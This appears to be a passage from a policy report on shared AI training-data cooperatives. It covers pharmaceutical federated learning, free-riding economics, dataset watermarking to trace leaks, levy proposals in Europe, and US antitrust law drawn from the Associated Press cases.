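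Together, the ten companies trained on more than 2.6 billion laboratory results, covering over 21 million molecules and more than 40,000 kinds of test. To measure the gain, each company compared the joint model with one trained only on its own data. Heyndrickx and colleagues reported in 2023 that every company's model improved overall. The gains were modest. The project reported that the joint models were about 4% better at sorting active molecules from inactive ones and about 2% better at estimating the strength of an effect. Their ability to make confident predictions about new kinds of molecule rose by about 10%.

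Each addition of data helped, but less than the one before. The ten companies already had a lot of data, and a small firm might have gained more. The largest improvements came in tests of safety and of how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug. Every company runs similar tests, whatever disease it is working on, so one company's results are useful to the others. Sharing these results also reveals less than sharing results on a secret target. AI developers likewise have the most to gain from sharing data that they all need but cannot sell.

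The AI Structural Biology (AISB) consortium, a newer group managed by the Berlin software company Apheris, applies the same approach to the shapes of proteins. It trains OpenFold3, an open counterpart to Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3. The model predicts a protein's shape and how a small molecule fits into it. Relatively few entries in the world's public archive of protein structures show the sort of molecule that becomes a drug. Drug companies have determined many more such structures but keep them private. In October 2025 Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson in the training, with several thousand private structures between them.

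Johnson & Johnson took part in both projects, which suggests that it found the first worthwhile. A few thousand structures are a much smaller contribution than MELLODDY's billions of results, but each structure can take months of laboratory work. Because the two projects pool such different kinds of data, MELLODDY's percentages are a poor guide to what AISB will gain.

Language-model developers could not simply copy this arrangement. Drug companies sell drugs and use models as tools, so ten rivals can own the same trunk and still compete. For OpenAI or Google, the model is the product, so training one jointly would remove the difference between their products. Each member could also query its copy to find out what the others had contributed, since language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data. Federated learning would suit tools that developers use in-house, such as a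 program that recognises attempts to get help with a weapon. Each developer sees different attempts, none wants to show its users' conversations to a rival, and customers rarely choose a model for its filter.

### The case for public money

MLCommons and Common Crawl together took in about $9.3 million in 2024, less than a thousandth of the $10 billion or more that developers probably spent on training data in 2025. Donors and members have kept both organizations running but have paid for little checking.

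Taxpayers could pay instead, and an October 2026 declaration on web data for European public AI makes a case for this. Common Crawl's history supports the idea in one respect, because a single family's foundation funded the archive for fifteen years and a European government could easily match its gifts. The European Union has already funded a similar project, giving €8.5 million from 2022 to OpenWebSearch.eu, in which 14 research institutions and computing centres built an open index of the web.

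Public funding would not settle the dispute with publishers. European copyright law lets owners opt their works out of automated copying, except for scientific research, so a public archive open to commercial developers would have to respect the same requests that Common Crawl receives. A public body might still handle them better, because it could pay for licences and publishers could complain to an elected government.

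### How close the arrangements come to a cooperative

| Body | Legal form | Who pays | What it holds | Who decides | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons | American business league, run as a consortium | Members ($3.1 million in 2024) and sponsors ($4.4 million) | Speech, image and driving data; tests | A board that voting members elect | Anyone, for the open datasets |
| Common Crawl | American charity | Donors; revenue of $1.5 million in 2024 | More than 300 billion web pages | Its own board | Anyone |
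| Mozilla Data Collective | British social enterprise | Mozilla Foundation ($10 million at the start) and platform fees | Hundreds of datasets in over 300 languages | Contributors, for their own data; the organisation, for the platform | Whoever each contributor allows |
| MELLODDY, 2019 to 2022 | Project under a contract between partners | The European Union and the drug companies, about €18 million | A joint part of a model; the data stayed with its owners | The partners | The ten drug companies |
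| AISB | Consortium under a private manager | Drug companies | A jointly trained model; the data stays with its owners | The companies, with Apheris | The companies that take part |

None of these is a cooperative in the strict sense. MLCommons comes closest among the permanent bodies, since its members elect the board and pay dues. But some of its largest payers cannot vote, and its stated purpose is to benefit science and society rather than its members. American tax law also bars a business league from distributing its earnings to members, whereas a cooperative may return a surplus to members in proportion to how much they use its services.

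Common Crawl's users don't own it or elect the people who run it. Mozilla Data Collective gives rights to data suppliers rather than developers, and each supplier has rights only over its own dataset. In MELLODDY, largely the same companies paid, contributed and benefited, as they would in a cooperative, but they shared a model for three years without setting up a joint enterprise to own it. AISB's users are in a similar position, with a private company as the intermediary.

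The leading AI developers have used free data, paid for joint measurement and made small donations, but they have not yet built a jointly owned body that makes checked training data for all of them. Drug companies, which compete at least as hard, managed to pool their data only because no company had to hand its data over.

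## How can members stop free riding?

Developers can use Common Crawl's archive without donating, and until 2023 almost none of them donated. If a cooperative published its data the same way, its members would be tempted to stop paying.

### Four payers and one free rider

In the earlier example, five developers each paid 2 for a dataset worth 3 to each of them. Now suppose they plan to publish it, and one expects the others to go ahead regardless. If that developer doesn't contribute, the other four pay 10/4 = 2.5 each and end up 0.5 ahead, while the fifth pays nothing and ends up 3 ahead.

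None of the four paying developers would gain by leaving too. If one did, the remaining three would owe 10/3 = 3.33 each, more than the data is worth to them. They would drop the project, and the developer that left would lose its net gain of 0.5. Four payers and one free rider is therefore a stable arrangement, although each payer would rather be the free rider.

The five might never reach it. Suppose that they decide separately whether to sign, and that the project goes ahead if at least four do. Let *q* be the chance that any other developer signs. A developer that signs gains 0.5 if exactly three others sign and 1 if all four do. One that stays out gains 3 if all four others sign, and otherwise nothing. The two choices are equally good when

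4*q*³(1 − *q*) × 0.5 + *q*⁴ × 1 = *q*⁴ × 3,

so when *q* is one half. At least four of the five then sign in only 6 of 32 equally likely cases. A dataset that would leave the group 5 better off gets made about 19% of the time.

Real developers would talk first, but each would still want to be the one that doesn't pay. Free riding also grows with the size of the group. If 20 developers each gained 3, four payers would still be enough, and the other 16 could use the data for free.

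### What a fence costs

If only members can log in to use the data, a developer that joins the other four gains 3 − 2 = 1, and one that stays out gains nothing, so all five join. Whether rivals may lawfully shut others out depends on competition law.

Restricting the data to members also keeps out universities, small companies and the public. Suppose 40 outsiders would each gain 0.2 from the data. Because copies cost almost nothing, excluding them wastes 8, which is more than the 5 that the members gain together. Charging outsiders a reduced fee would be better. If each paid 0.1, they would contribute 4, leaving the five members to split the remaining 6, or 1.2 each.

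It is hard to estimate the value of uses that nobody has thought of yet. DeBenedictis, Andrew and Kelly (2025), in *Kickstarting Collaborative, AI-Ready Datasets in the Life Sciences with Government-funded Projects*, point to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 200,000 experimental results built by thousands of researchers over 50 years. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 on that archive. Restricting access to data also leads to duplicated work. Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* reports that European researchers each work with their own copy of the web, partly because the rules on sharing data differ between countries.

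Restricting safety data to members can be counterproductive. If a set of examples teaches models to refuse to help with a poison, members also benefit when outsiders train on it.

Reduced fees for universities create a loophole, because a company could get the data through one. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, foresee a similar loophole, in which a company gives data and money to a non-profit that trains the model for it. They propose checking any model that a company sells, whoever trained it.

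### Copies are hard to trace

Excluding non-members works only if the members keep the data to themselves. One employee can send a whole dataset to a competitor in minutes, and a model trained on it is hard to tell apart from other models.

Chan and colleagues suggest planting digital signatures. Before handing over a copy of the data, the keeper adds some inputs paired with secret answers. A model trained on the copy should give those answers when the keeper enters the inputs, and other models should not. Suppose the keeper plants 20 pairs, and an innocent model has one chance in 1,000 of giving each secret answer. The chance that it gives at least three is about 1,140 × 0.001³, or roughly one in 900,000. If each member's copy has different pairs, the keeper can also tell from the answers which member leaked the data.

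Chan and colleagues doubt whether any method can meet all their requirements. The signatures must be hard to find, must work even if a model trains on the data only once, and must not make the model worse. Some training techniques weaken them. A free rider could also have a language model reword every problem, which would remove the planted text but keep the mathematics. Planting false answers would make verified data less reliable, so the keeper would have to plant something harmless, such as an invented street name.

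A stricter check covers the whole training run. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records which data it used in between. A checker picks some intervals, repeats the training and compares the results. Repeating every interval would take as much computation as the original run, and no method of choosing a few comes with a formal guarantee. The checker also needs the model's weights, which developers guard closely. Members might agree to share them as a condition of joining, but outsiders have no reason to.

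Owners of published text have the same difficulty. Like Company, a publisher, sued Google in Hungary over its Gemini chatbot, and the case went to the European Union's Court of Justice. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), a formal recommendation to the judges, Szpunar found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles, but he presumed that the chatbot had used them to answer users' questions. Such retrieval is easier to see because the answers draw on particular articles. ITIF, an American think tank that opposes compulsory payment for training, concedes in *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026) that owners may have difficulty finding out whether a model trained on their works.

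Competitors can also copy members' own products by training cheaper models on the text that AI companies sell. Vincent, a computing researcher who writes about bargaining over data, argues that this risk gives AI companies a reason to support enforceable rules. In an invented example, a laboratory is about to lose $5 billion of contracts to a copied model. Rules that stopped the copying would leave it $2 billion better off, even if they also made it pay $3 billion for its training data. Vincent expects the few biggest winners, however, to prefer unclear rules.

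### The 1918 case and hot news

A cooperative could also sue outsiders that copy its data. The leading U.S. case is the Supreme Court's *International News Service v. The Associated Press* (1918). During the First World War, the Allies barred Hearst's International News Service (INS) from their telegraph lines because they thought its reports too favourable to Germany. INS staff then took AP's war news from its public bulletin boards and the early editions of members' newspapers, rewrote it and sent it to INS papers without crediting AP. Because of the time difference, INS papers in the western United States could print the news as early as AP's members there.

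In *International News Service v. Associated Press*, AP sued on its members' behalf, and the Court accepted that an association could do so. Brandeis counted more than 800 dailies that AP supplied and about 400 that subscribed to INS.

Copyright did not help AP, because it does not cover facts. Justice Mahlon Pitney, writing for the majority, relied on unfair competition instead. AP had spent money and labour on gathering the news, and INS was trying to "reap where it has not sown". The Court gave AP a limited right, which it called quasi-property, over fresh or "hot" news. AP could enforce it against competitors but not the public, and only for as long as its members needed to profit from their work. Pitney also dismissed the complaint that AP had used INS's published reports as tips, because AP had investigated them before selling the results, as news agencies commonly did.

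Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that people may generally use knowledge that others have produced, even for profit and without payment, unless they obtain it by something like deceit or a breach of contract. He thought a new private right could seriously harm the public unless the law set clear limits to it, and that Congress was better equipped than a court to set them. His objection applies to checked data too, because a right over verified facts might let a cooperative charge for telling people the correct dose of a medicine. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes would have stopped INS from copying only for a limited time, and only if it failed to credit AP.

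Little of the ruling is still law. Judge Learned Hand refused in 1929 to extend it to copied silk designs. In 1938 the Supreme Court held that federal courts could not make general common law, which left the matter to the states. The Copyright Act of 1976 then overrode most of the state law based on the ruling.

New York still recognizes a narrow claim for misappropriating "hot news." The plaintiff must show that it gathered time-sensitive information at a cost, that a direct competitor is free riding on that work, and that such copying would threaten the existence or quality of the plaintiff's product. A cooperative could probably meet most of these conditions against a competing developer, but time-sensitivity would depend on the data. A worked mathematics problem would not qualify because it stays useful for years, though election results might.

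AI lawsuits have not revived the hot news doctrine. In the newspapers' suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, the federal court for the Southern District of New York (2025) held that the newspapers had not plausibly alleged hot news claims. The judge dismissed the claims with prejudice, so the newspapers cannot refile them, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). Months later the same judge dismissed a claim by Ziff Davis, a digital publisher, that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself by training on its articles, because federal copyright law displaced the claim. Ziff Davis also failed to show that instructions telling bots not to copy its websites counted as a technical barrier, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis' Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports. A data cooperative would be safer requiring a login and a signed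 contract than posting a notice on an open page.

### Publishing later

The cooperative could give members the data immediately and publish it after a delay. If outsiders eventually get a fraction *f* of its value, a developer gains 3*f* by staying out and 1 by joining the other four, so it joins if *f* is below one third. If the data loses half its value each year, an outsider would gain 1.5 with a one-year delay and 0.75 with a two-year delay. Joining becomes the better choice once the delay exceeds about 19 months.

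DeBenedictis and colleagues recommend a similar period, one to two years, for some biological data, but their reason is that researchers need time to publish papers and file patents before others see their results. A fixed delay might even speed up sharing, because scientists could no longer hold data back until a paper was ready.

Delaying public release suits data that loses value predictably. If a dataset stays useful for ten years, the cooperative would have to wait much longer to release it, and the public would lose most of the benefit.

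### Charging members

Splitting costs equally can drive members out even when the cooperative can keep non-members from using the data. Suppose the five developers gain 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 3 each. The total gain is still 15 and an equal share of the cost is still 2, so the developer that gains 1 would be better off leaving.

| Gain from the data | Equal share | Share in proportion to gain |
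|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.67 |

If five developers split a cost of 10 equally, the smallest would pay 2 to gain 1, so it stays out. The other four then owe 2.5 each, and the one that gains 2 leaves. The remaining three owe 3.33 each, so another leaves. The last two would owe 5 each, which only one of them could justify. The cooperative collapses although the data is worth more than it costs. If each developer instead pays two thirds of its gain, every member ends up ahead.

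Nobody can observe these gains, and each member has a reason to understate its own. Revenue is a rough substitute. A cooperative with *n* members and a yearly cost *C* could charge everyone a basic fee *F* and divide the rest by revenue:

assessment = *F* + (*C* − *nF*) × (member's revenue ÷ all members' revenue).

If the total cost is 10 and five members each pay a basic fee of 0.5, the remaining 7.5 is split by revenue. A developer with 40% of the group's revenue would pay 0.5 + 7.5 × 0.4 = 3.5, and one with 4% would pay 0.8. The members would still have to agree on which revenue counts, since some sell models by subscription and others build them into a search engine or an office program. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, ran into this problem with his proposed interim fee of 5% to 7% of AI companies' global revenue. Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright*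 objected that it was unclear whose revenue he meant, and from which activity.

Usage fees avoid that argument but discourage members from using data that costs nothing to copy. The fees make more sense for secret tests, because every run takes computing and staff time.

Members could also pay in data, as AP's members did when they sent in local news. Suppose the five members owe $2 million each and the cooperative credits $1,000 for every medical question that passes its checks. A member that contributes 600 good questions would pay $1.4 million in cash. If the cooperative counted questions without checking them, members would send whatever was cheapest to produce. DeBenedictis and colleagues propose that American agencies pay research grants in instalments that depend on depositing data. A cooperative could likewise withhold each quarter's new material from a member until that member's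 own contribution had passed the checks.

Leading developers would probably contribute tasks that no longer challenge their own models, though weaker members might still want them. The credit for a task should therefore depend on how many members can still use it.

### Pledges, grants and licences

A pledge that takes effect only if all five developers sign can fund open data without restricting access. Any one refusal cancels the project, so each developer chooses between a gain of 1 and nothing. But the threat to cancel is weak, because the other four would still gain 0.5 each by starting again without the developer that refused, and that developer knows this. With 100 possible members, all of them would probably never sign.

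A rule that nobody pays until four developers have signed removes the risk that the first developer to join a new cooperative will pay 10 alone. Such pledges work better when only members can use the data, because a developer that stays out then gets nothing.

Public money may get a dataset made without ending free riding. If a government paid 5 of the dataset's cost of 10 and the data were open, two developers could cover the rest at 2.5 each while the other three paid nothing. The grant would work better if the government paid it only if all five developers paid 1 each. DeBenedictis and colleagues propose grants of $1 million to $5 million for choosing biological datasets and testing how to collect them, and grants of $10 million to $50 million for collecting them. The data would be open to companies as well as universities, so taxpayers in one country would also pay for data used by developers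 in others.

A licence could let everyone read the data but require payment from companies that train on it. GPT-NL, a Dutch project to build a language model on data whose owners consent, uses a version of this. Its publishers receive no money at first and share half of the revenue from licensing the model, according to Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright*, whose author campaigns for a levy. If the model sells poorly, the publishers will receive very little. Large developers have the revenue to make such a scheme worthwhile, but they decline to join, and a contract cannot force them to.

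### A public data trust

Chan and colleagues proposed a national public trust that could put pressure on those developers. Trustees acting for the public would collect text and images from the web, document them and license them to commercial developers for a percentage of the revenue from their models. The money would go to funds for artists and other people whose work AI models learn from, much as Canada's levy on blank cassettes and CDs went to musicians. Some of it could pay for the trust, so that it would depend less on the government.

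The trust could attract developers without compelling them. It would save them the work of gathering data, and might be able to license material that carries no clear permission. A certificate, like the Fair Trade label, would identify companies that used only the trust's data. It would work only if enough customers preferred certified products to cover the extra cost, and Chan and colleagues could not establish whether they would. Their stricter alternative is a law requiring the trust's permission before anyone trains a commercial model on web data.

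Chan and colleagues would treat safety data differently, with the trust paying for it and publishing it without conditions. Everyone benefits from safer models, but a developer that spends less on safety data may be able to compete harder.

Chan and colleagues describe several ways the trust could fail. Developers could lobby the government or influence the trustees, and a government could demand data for its own purposes. Models might learn to produce good training data, which would weaken the trust's bargaining position, so Chan and colleagues suggest setting up the trust early. The trust would also have to rely on the imperfect checks described above to prove that developers used no other data. They admit that if only the developer holds the finished model, the trust can do little to confirm that the model on sale is the one it inspected.

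Since 2023, developers have spent heavily on tasks made by hired experts, so a trust built around web data would control less of what they need. The plan also covers data from paid annotators, but the trust would get that data only if workers opted in or a government ordered the transfer.

### Open Future's collective payment plan

Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes that any company selling access in the European Union to a model trained on publicly available content pay a percentage of its EU revenue into one fund. This avoids the need to prove what went into each model. The duty would apply wherever the company was based and wherever it trained the model. In return, copyright owners would lose the right to opt out of such training, which they now have under Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive.

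Most of the fund would go to copyright owners through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. Owners could not waive their claim to payment. A fixed share would go to those who look after public content, such as libraries, archives, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters. Research and open-source releases would be exempt until somebody sold access to the model. Content behind a paywall would stay outside the scheme, and its owners could still sell licences. Developers would still need permission to look up articles while answering users' questions.

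The French developer Mistral had called for a levy earlier in 2026. It suggested 1% to 1.5% of revenue, according to an AFP report carried by Black Belt News Network, though Electron Libre's *Mistral proposes a fund for culture* gives 3% to 5%. At AFP's figures, a company with €1 billion of EU revenue would pay €10 million to €15 million a year. Open Future consulted Mistral about its plan but says the proposal is its own. Mistral has an interest in the outcome because ending opt-outs would give it easier access to data while its larger American competitors paid most of the levy.

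The idea has some political support. The European Commission ran a consultation on copyright until 3 November (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). Two weeks later, Germany and ten other countries asked for new legislation (Euronews, *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules*, 2026). Teraz.sk's *Trinásť krajín EÚ navrhuje, aby firmy vyvíjajúce AI platili umelcov* (2026) reports that by 3 December the group had grown to thirteen and had asked the Commission to consider a legal right for creators to be paid when someone uses their works to develop AI.

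### Objections to compulsory payment

ITIF argues that nobody can calculate how much each work contributed to a model. A charge on revenue doesn't require that calculation, but the fund would still need a rule for dividing the money. ITIF also expects developers to train outside Europe and avoid European data, leaving models weaker in European languages. Under Open Future's plan, neither step would avoid the charge, because it depends on sales in Europe and is the same whatever public content a company uses. A company could still avoid it by withdrawing its products from Europe.

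ITIF's warning that the money would go mainly to large media groups and collecting societies is harder to answer. Open Future would guarantee authors and performers a share, but the size of each is still undecided. ITIF also thinks a compulsory scheme would crowd out the licensing deals developers are now signing. Open Future replies that those deals involve only the largest companies on both sides, and its plan would still let owners of paywalled content make them.

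Some creators object to losing the right to refuse. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* warns that a compulsory licence reduces an author's control to a claim for money. Such a licence might also breach the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, which limits exceptions to special cases that do not interfere with the normal sale of a work or unreasonably harm its author. A licence covering almost every work would be hard to justify as a special case. According to Electron Libre, French producers preferred voluntary licences when Mistral made its proposal, while the music rights society Sacem cautiously welcomed the proposal.

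How the fund spends the money also matters. A study for the European Parliament (2025) cites evidence that creators produce less after learning that developers train AI on their works, and argues that policy should sustain the supply of new, high-quality data. Paying for old works would do little to maintain that supply. It also would not cover the work of checking a medical question, unless the fund counted a shared data body as a keeper of public content.

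## When would a data cooperative break competition law?

Limiting a shared data store to paying members stops outsiders from free riding on it, but rivals who agree to keep something from their competitors may be breaking competition law. The main American statute is the Sherman Act of 1890, whose first section bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue, and so can private parties, who collect three times their losses if they win.

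### Condemned outright or weighed case by case

Almost every contract restrains trade a little, because it commits the parties to each other, so in 1911 the Supreme Court read the Sherman Act as banning only unreasonable restraints. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", without asking what effect they had. These include agreements between rivals to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers, and people who make them can go to prison.

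Judges weigh most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition in some market. The defendants may then show that it brings benefits, such as a product that none of them could have made alone. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefits.

Suppose five developers split the cost of 10,000 checked medical questions. A court would weigh that agreement's benefits against any harm to competition, and the developers could easily show a benefit because each gets the questions for a fifth of the price. If they also agreed on what to charge hospitals for their models, the court would find that part illegal without weighing its benefits.

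### The case against the Associated Press

The government sued AP and its member publishers in 1942 for restraining trade in news and trying to monopolise part of it. It mainly objected that the bylaws stopped members from selling news to outsiders and let each member obstruct membership applications from its competitors. It also challenged a contract under which AP and the Canadian Press supplied news only to each other.

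In 1943, three district judges ruled without a full trial that the admission rules were illegal, relying on facts that AP admitted. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that ruling in June 1945. Justice Hugo Black wrote for four of the eight justices who took part, and Justice Felix Frankfurter reached the same result for his own reasons.

Black held that the bylaws restrained trade on their face, whatever effect they had already had. He rejected four defences:

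- AP was a cooperative. Black replied that Congress had exempted farm cooperatives expressly, and that publishers could not escape the law by adopting a membership scheme.
- Newspapers could buy from other agencies. Black thought it enough that a newspaper without AP's news would probably be at a disadvantage, even if it could survive.
- Owners may choose whom to sell to. Black accepted this for a single owner but not for rivals who had pooled their power to buy and sell news.
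- The Constitution protects the press. Black answered that it guarantees the freedom to publish, but not the freedom to combine to stop others from publishing.

AI developers could raise the first three defences too. For instance, an excluded start-up could buy tasks from Mercor, but on Black's reasoning that alone would not make its exclusion lawful.

### What the decree allowed

The district court banned the admission rules and let AP write new ones on two conditions. The new bylaws could not let members in an applicant's city and field set or waive conditions on its admission, and they had to state that AP would ignore any effect the applicant might have on competition with those members.

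The judges did not object to newspapers pooling their news. They also declined to hold that three other restrictions were illegal on their own: the bylaw reserving AP's news for members, the bylaw barring members from giving their local news to outsiders, and the Canadian contract. They suspended these restrictions only until AP changed its admission rules. The government appealed, seeking a permanent ban, and all eight justices rejected it.

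Justice William Douglas stressed how narrow the ruling was. He assumed that a newspaper in Seattle and one in New York could lawfully agree to send news only to each other. He wrote that the decree did not require AP to accept every applicant, and that it would raise different problems if AP later froze its membership for everyone.

### The justices who disagreed

Frankfurter voted against AP mainly because its product was news. He wrote that truth and understanding were not goods "like peanuts or potatoes", and that the public needed news from as many sources as possible. His reasoning might apply to a shared store of election facts, but it applies much less to a set of programming exercises.

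Justice Owen Roberts dissented, and Chief Justice Harlan Stone joined him. Roberts thought AP's members were keeping what they had paid for. Two publishers could surely hire a reporter together and agree not to give the reports away, and he had assumed that many publishers could do the same. He also pointed out that AP had strong competitors. In 1942 AP spent about $13.0 million, United Press (UP) $8.6 million and the International News Service $9.4 million. Roberts complained that he could not tell which kind of violation Black had found.

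Roberts also warned that the decree might leave AP or UP with a monopoly. In Le's model, UP would probably have closed if AP had been open to all, which partly supports him, but readers would still have been better off. An open data cooperative could likewise become the dominant supplier of the data it makes.

In a separate dissent, Justice Frank Murphy objected that the government had not shown that a lack of AP's news had caused any newspaper to fail or kept one from opening. He would have required a trial.

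The Supreme Court has since moved some way towards Murphy's view. In 1985 it considered a buying cooperative of office-supply shops that had expelled a member, and held that courts should weigh such exclusions case by case unless the cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something rivals need to compete.

### What the ruling suggests for AI data

Rivals may pool data and restrict it to paying members, but they may not use admission to keep competitors out. A cooperative of five small start-ups could probably choose its members freely, because an excluded developer would have plenty of alternatives, but a cooperative of the five largest developers would have much less freedom to do so.

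The legal risk also depends on the type of data. Developers can get worked mathematics problems from many suppliers, so a cooperative that refused to share them would do limited harm to competition. But if hospitals bought only models that had a score on one secret test, whoever ran that test would control something every developer selling to hospitals needed. A cooperative should therefore be most careful about whom it excludes from its held-out tests, even though these are the data it most needs to keep secret. It can keep the questions secret from everyone and still test any developer's model for a fee.

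### Buying together

A buying group can save money by avoiding repeated work, or by using its size to push down what sellers earn. Competition law objects to the second. Suppose physicians offer 100 hours of question-writing for every dollar of hourly pay, so 10,000 hours at $100 and 20,000 at $200, and that an hour is worth $200 to developers. Developers that compete for physicians would bid the pay up to $200. A joint buyer paying *w* dollars an hour would gain

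(200 − *w*) × 100*w*,

which is largest when *w* is 100. It would buy half as many hours and gain $1 million. The physicians' own gain, over the least they would have accepted, would fall from $2 million to $500,000. The physicians would therefore lose more than the developers gained, and half as many questions would get written.

The Supreme Court ruled in 1948 that beet growers could sue California sugar refiners for agreeing on the price they would pay for beets. The same principle protects workers from collusion among employers. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Google, Apple and four other technology companies for agreeing not to cold-call one another's employees with job offers. Four of the companies later paid $415 million to settle the employees' claims.

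A data cooperative also reduces experts' total earnings even when it doesn't lower their rate per question. Five developers that buy one shared set at $1,000 a question spend a fifth of what five separate sets would cost at that rate. A court would probably see this as a real saving, because it avoids paying physicians to write the same set five times. The members could use part of the saving to commission more questions. The cooperative's legal position would be weaker if it used its members' combined size to push the rate down to $500 a question.

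A cooperative of the leading developers would have a problem with size, because a few companies do most of the spending on training data. If Mercor's main customers bought only through the cooperative, Mercor would have almost nobody else to sell to. The cooperative should start with data its members are not already buying, such as safety tests and material in small languages, where it would add a buyer without replacing any.

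### Refusing to deal with a supplier

A developer acting alone may drop a supplier for any ordinary business reason. Many left Scale AI after Meta took a large stake in it, and each was free to decide it did not want a competitor's partner handling its data. If they had agreed to leave together, Scale could have accused them of a boycott.

Black compared AP's bylaws with earlier boycotts that the Supreme Court had condemned. In one, timber retailers combined against wholesalers who sold directly to consumers by circulating lists of those wholesalers. In another, dress designers refused to supply shops that also sold copies of their designs. The Court ruled against the designers although they argued that they were fighting piracy.

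These cases matter to a data cooperative because it would learn which suppliers do bad work. One company may lawfully blacklist a supplier, as some Chinese developers do, but a joint blacklist could ruin a supplier over one disputed batch. The cooperative would be safer publishing its checking standard, telling each member how a batch scored and letting members decide separately whom to hire. Members should be equally careful about agreeing to avoid a supplier they suspect of using pirated books. They could report the supplier to the authorities or write a rule that the cooperative itself will buy only data with clear rights.

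### Exchanging plans and prices

A data cooperative learns what its members' next models will do from their orders, how good those models are from their test results, and what they pay experts from their invoices. If it passed this information on, rivals could slow their own work when they saw that nobody was ahead, or settle on similar pay for experts without discussing it.

The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, points to Agri Stats, a company that collected data from meat producers. The Justice Department alleged that the reports Agri Stats sent back helped the producers raise prices and cut output. The two sides recently settled. The producers did not need to meet secretly, because the reports gave each of them enough information about the others.

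In the 1990s, American agencies issued guidance describing exchanges they considered safe in health care, and other industries followed it too. An outside party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, at least five companies had to contribute, and none could supply more than 25% of any figure. A cooperative of five equal developers would have met the last two conditions, but one whose largest member did 40% of the spending would not. The agencies have since withdrawn the guidance, but its conditions remain sensible precautions.

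### A law for joint research

In 1984, Congress passed what is now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to reassure companies that wanted to do research together. It extended the law to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004. According to the U.S. Code (2022), a joint venture under the Act may run experiments, collect and exchange research information, or make a product. Writing and checking test questions would probably fit this definition.

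Courts cannot condemn such a venture outright and must weigh its effects on competition, including competition in research. This protection is automatic, but the Department of Justice explains that a second one, a limit on damages, applies only to ventures that have notified the government. Under the U.S. Code, someone who sues a notified venture can recover actual losses, interest and legal costs, instead of triple damages. For example, an excluded start-up that proved a loss of $20 million would get $60 million from a cooperative that had not notified the government, but $20 million plus interest and costs from one that had.

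The U.S. Code sets out the procedure:

1. Within 90 days of signing a written agreement, the venture tells the Justice Department and the FTC who its members are and what it plans to do.
2. Within 30 days, one of the agencies publishes a short notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The rest of the filing stays confidential.
3. The venture reports every change in membership within 90 days, or risks losing the limit on damages.

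Neither agency approves the venture, and the government can still sue it.

MLCommons first filed in September 2020. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2026) lists 18 new members, 13 of them individuals, and two companies that had left. MLCommons filed these changes on 29 January, and the notice appeared on 26 March. The delay did not matter legally, because the limit on damages takes effect after 30 days even if the agencies publish nothing. The notice also records that membership remains open, which would help MLCommons if a competitor of its members accused it of exclusion.

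The Act does not cover everything that a venture's members agree on. Among other things, it excludes:

- exchanging information about prices, costs or sales that the venture does not need;
- dividing up markets;
- limiting members' other research, except where necessary to protect the venture's results or members' confidential information.

A cooperative that made members buy all their medical questions from it would therefore probably lose the Act's protection for that rule. It could still license the data it made, since the Act allows a venture to license its own intellectual property.

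A single ineligible foreign member could also remove the limit on damages for every member. For joint production, the limit applies only if the main facilities are in the United States and whoever controls each member is American or comes from a country that treats American companies equally in such ventures. It is unclear whether a dataset counts as research or a product, so a cooperative with Chinese or European members would need legal advice before filing.

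A body that keeps tests might instead qualify as a standards organisation if its procedures were open and balanced and included a right of appeal. But that part of the Act protects the organisation, not the companies that take part in its work, so it would do little for the developers.

### The letter about AP's news registry

Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The Associated Press did this for a planned online registry where publishers could list articles and the terms for using them. Christine Varney, then head of the department's Antitrust Division, wrote in *Response To Associated Press's Request For Business Review Letter* (2010) that the department had no present intention to challenge the plan.

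Her answer relied on promises AP had made. Any publisher could join on equal terms, whether or not it was an AP member. Publishers could sell the same articles elsewhere and use competing registries. Each would set its own prices, and nobody, including AP, could suggest prices to another. As the registry's operator, AP would necessarily see confidential information, but internal barriers would keep it from participants, and AP promised not to use it for other purposes. Varney also noted that a publisher could succeed without the registry.

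The letter is of limited use to a data cooperative because Varney gave no view on two arrangements that a cooperative might want. One is ownership shared with other publishers or users, since AP was to own the whole registry. The other is a blanket licence covering several owners' content. A jointly owned body would need its own letter, and the RSL Collective might need one for its planned blanket licence. Courts can be more flexible, since the Supreme Court held in 1979 that blanket licences for music deserved case-by-case review.

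### American guidance in 2026

Companies planning a data cooperative have little official antitrust guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them at the end of the Biden administration, advising companies to consult the statutes and court decisions instead. The American Action Forum notes that this is hard for companies without antitrust expertise. The agencies asked the public in February 2026 what new guidance should cover, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), and were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

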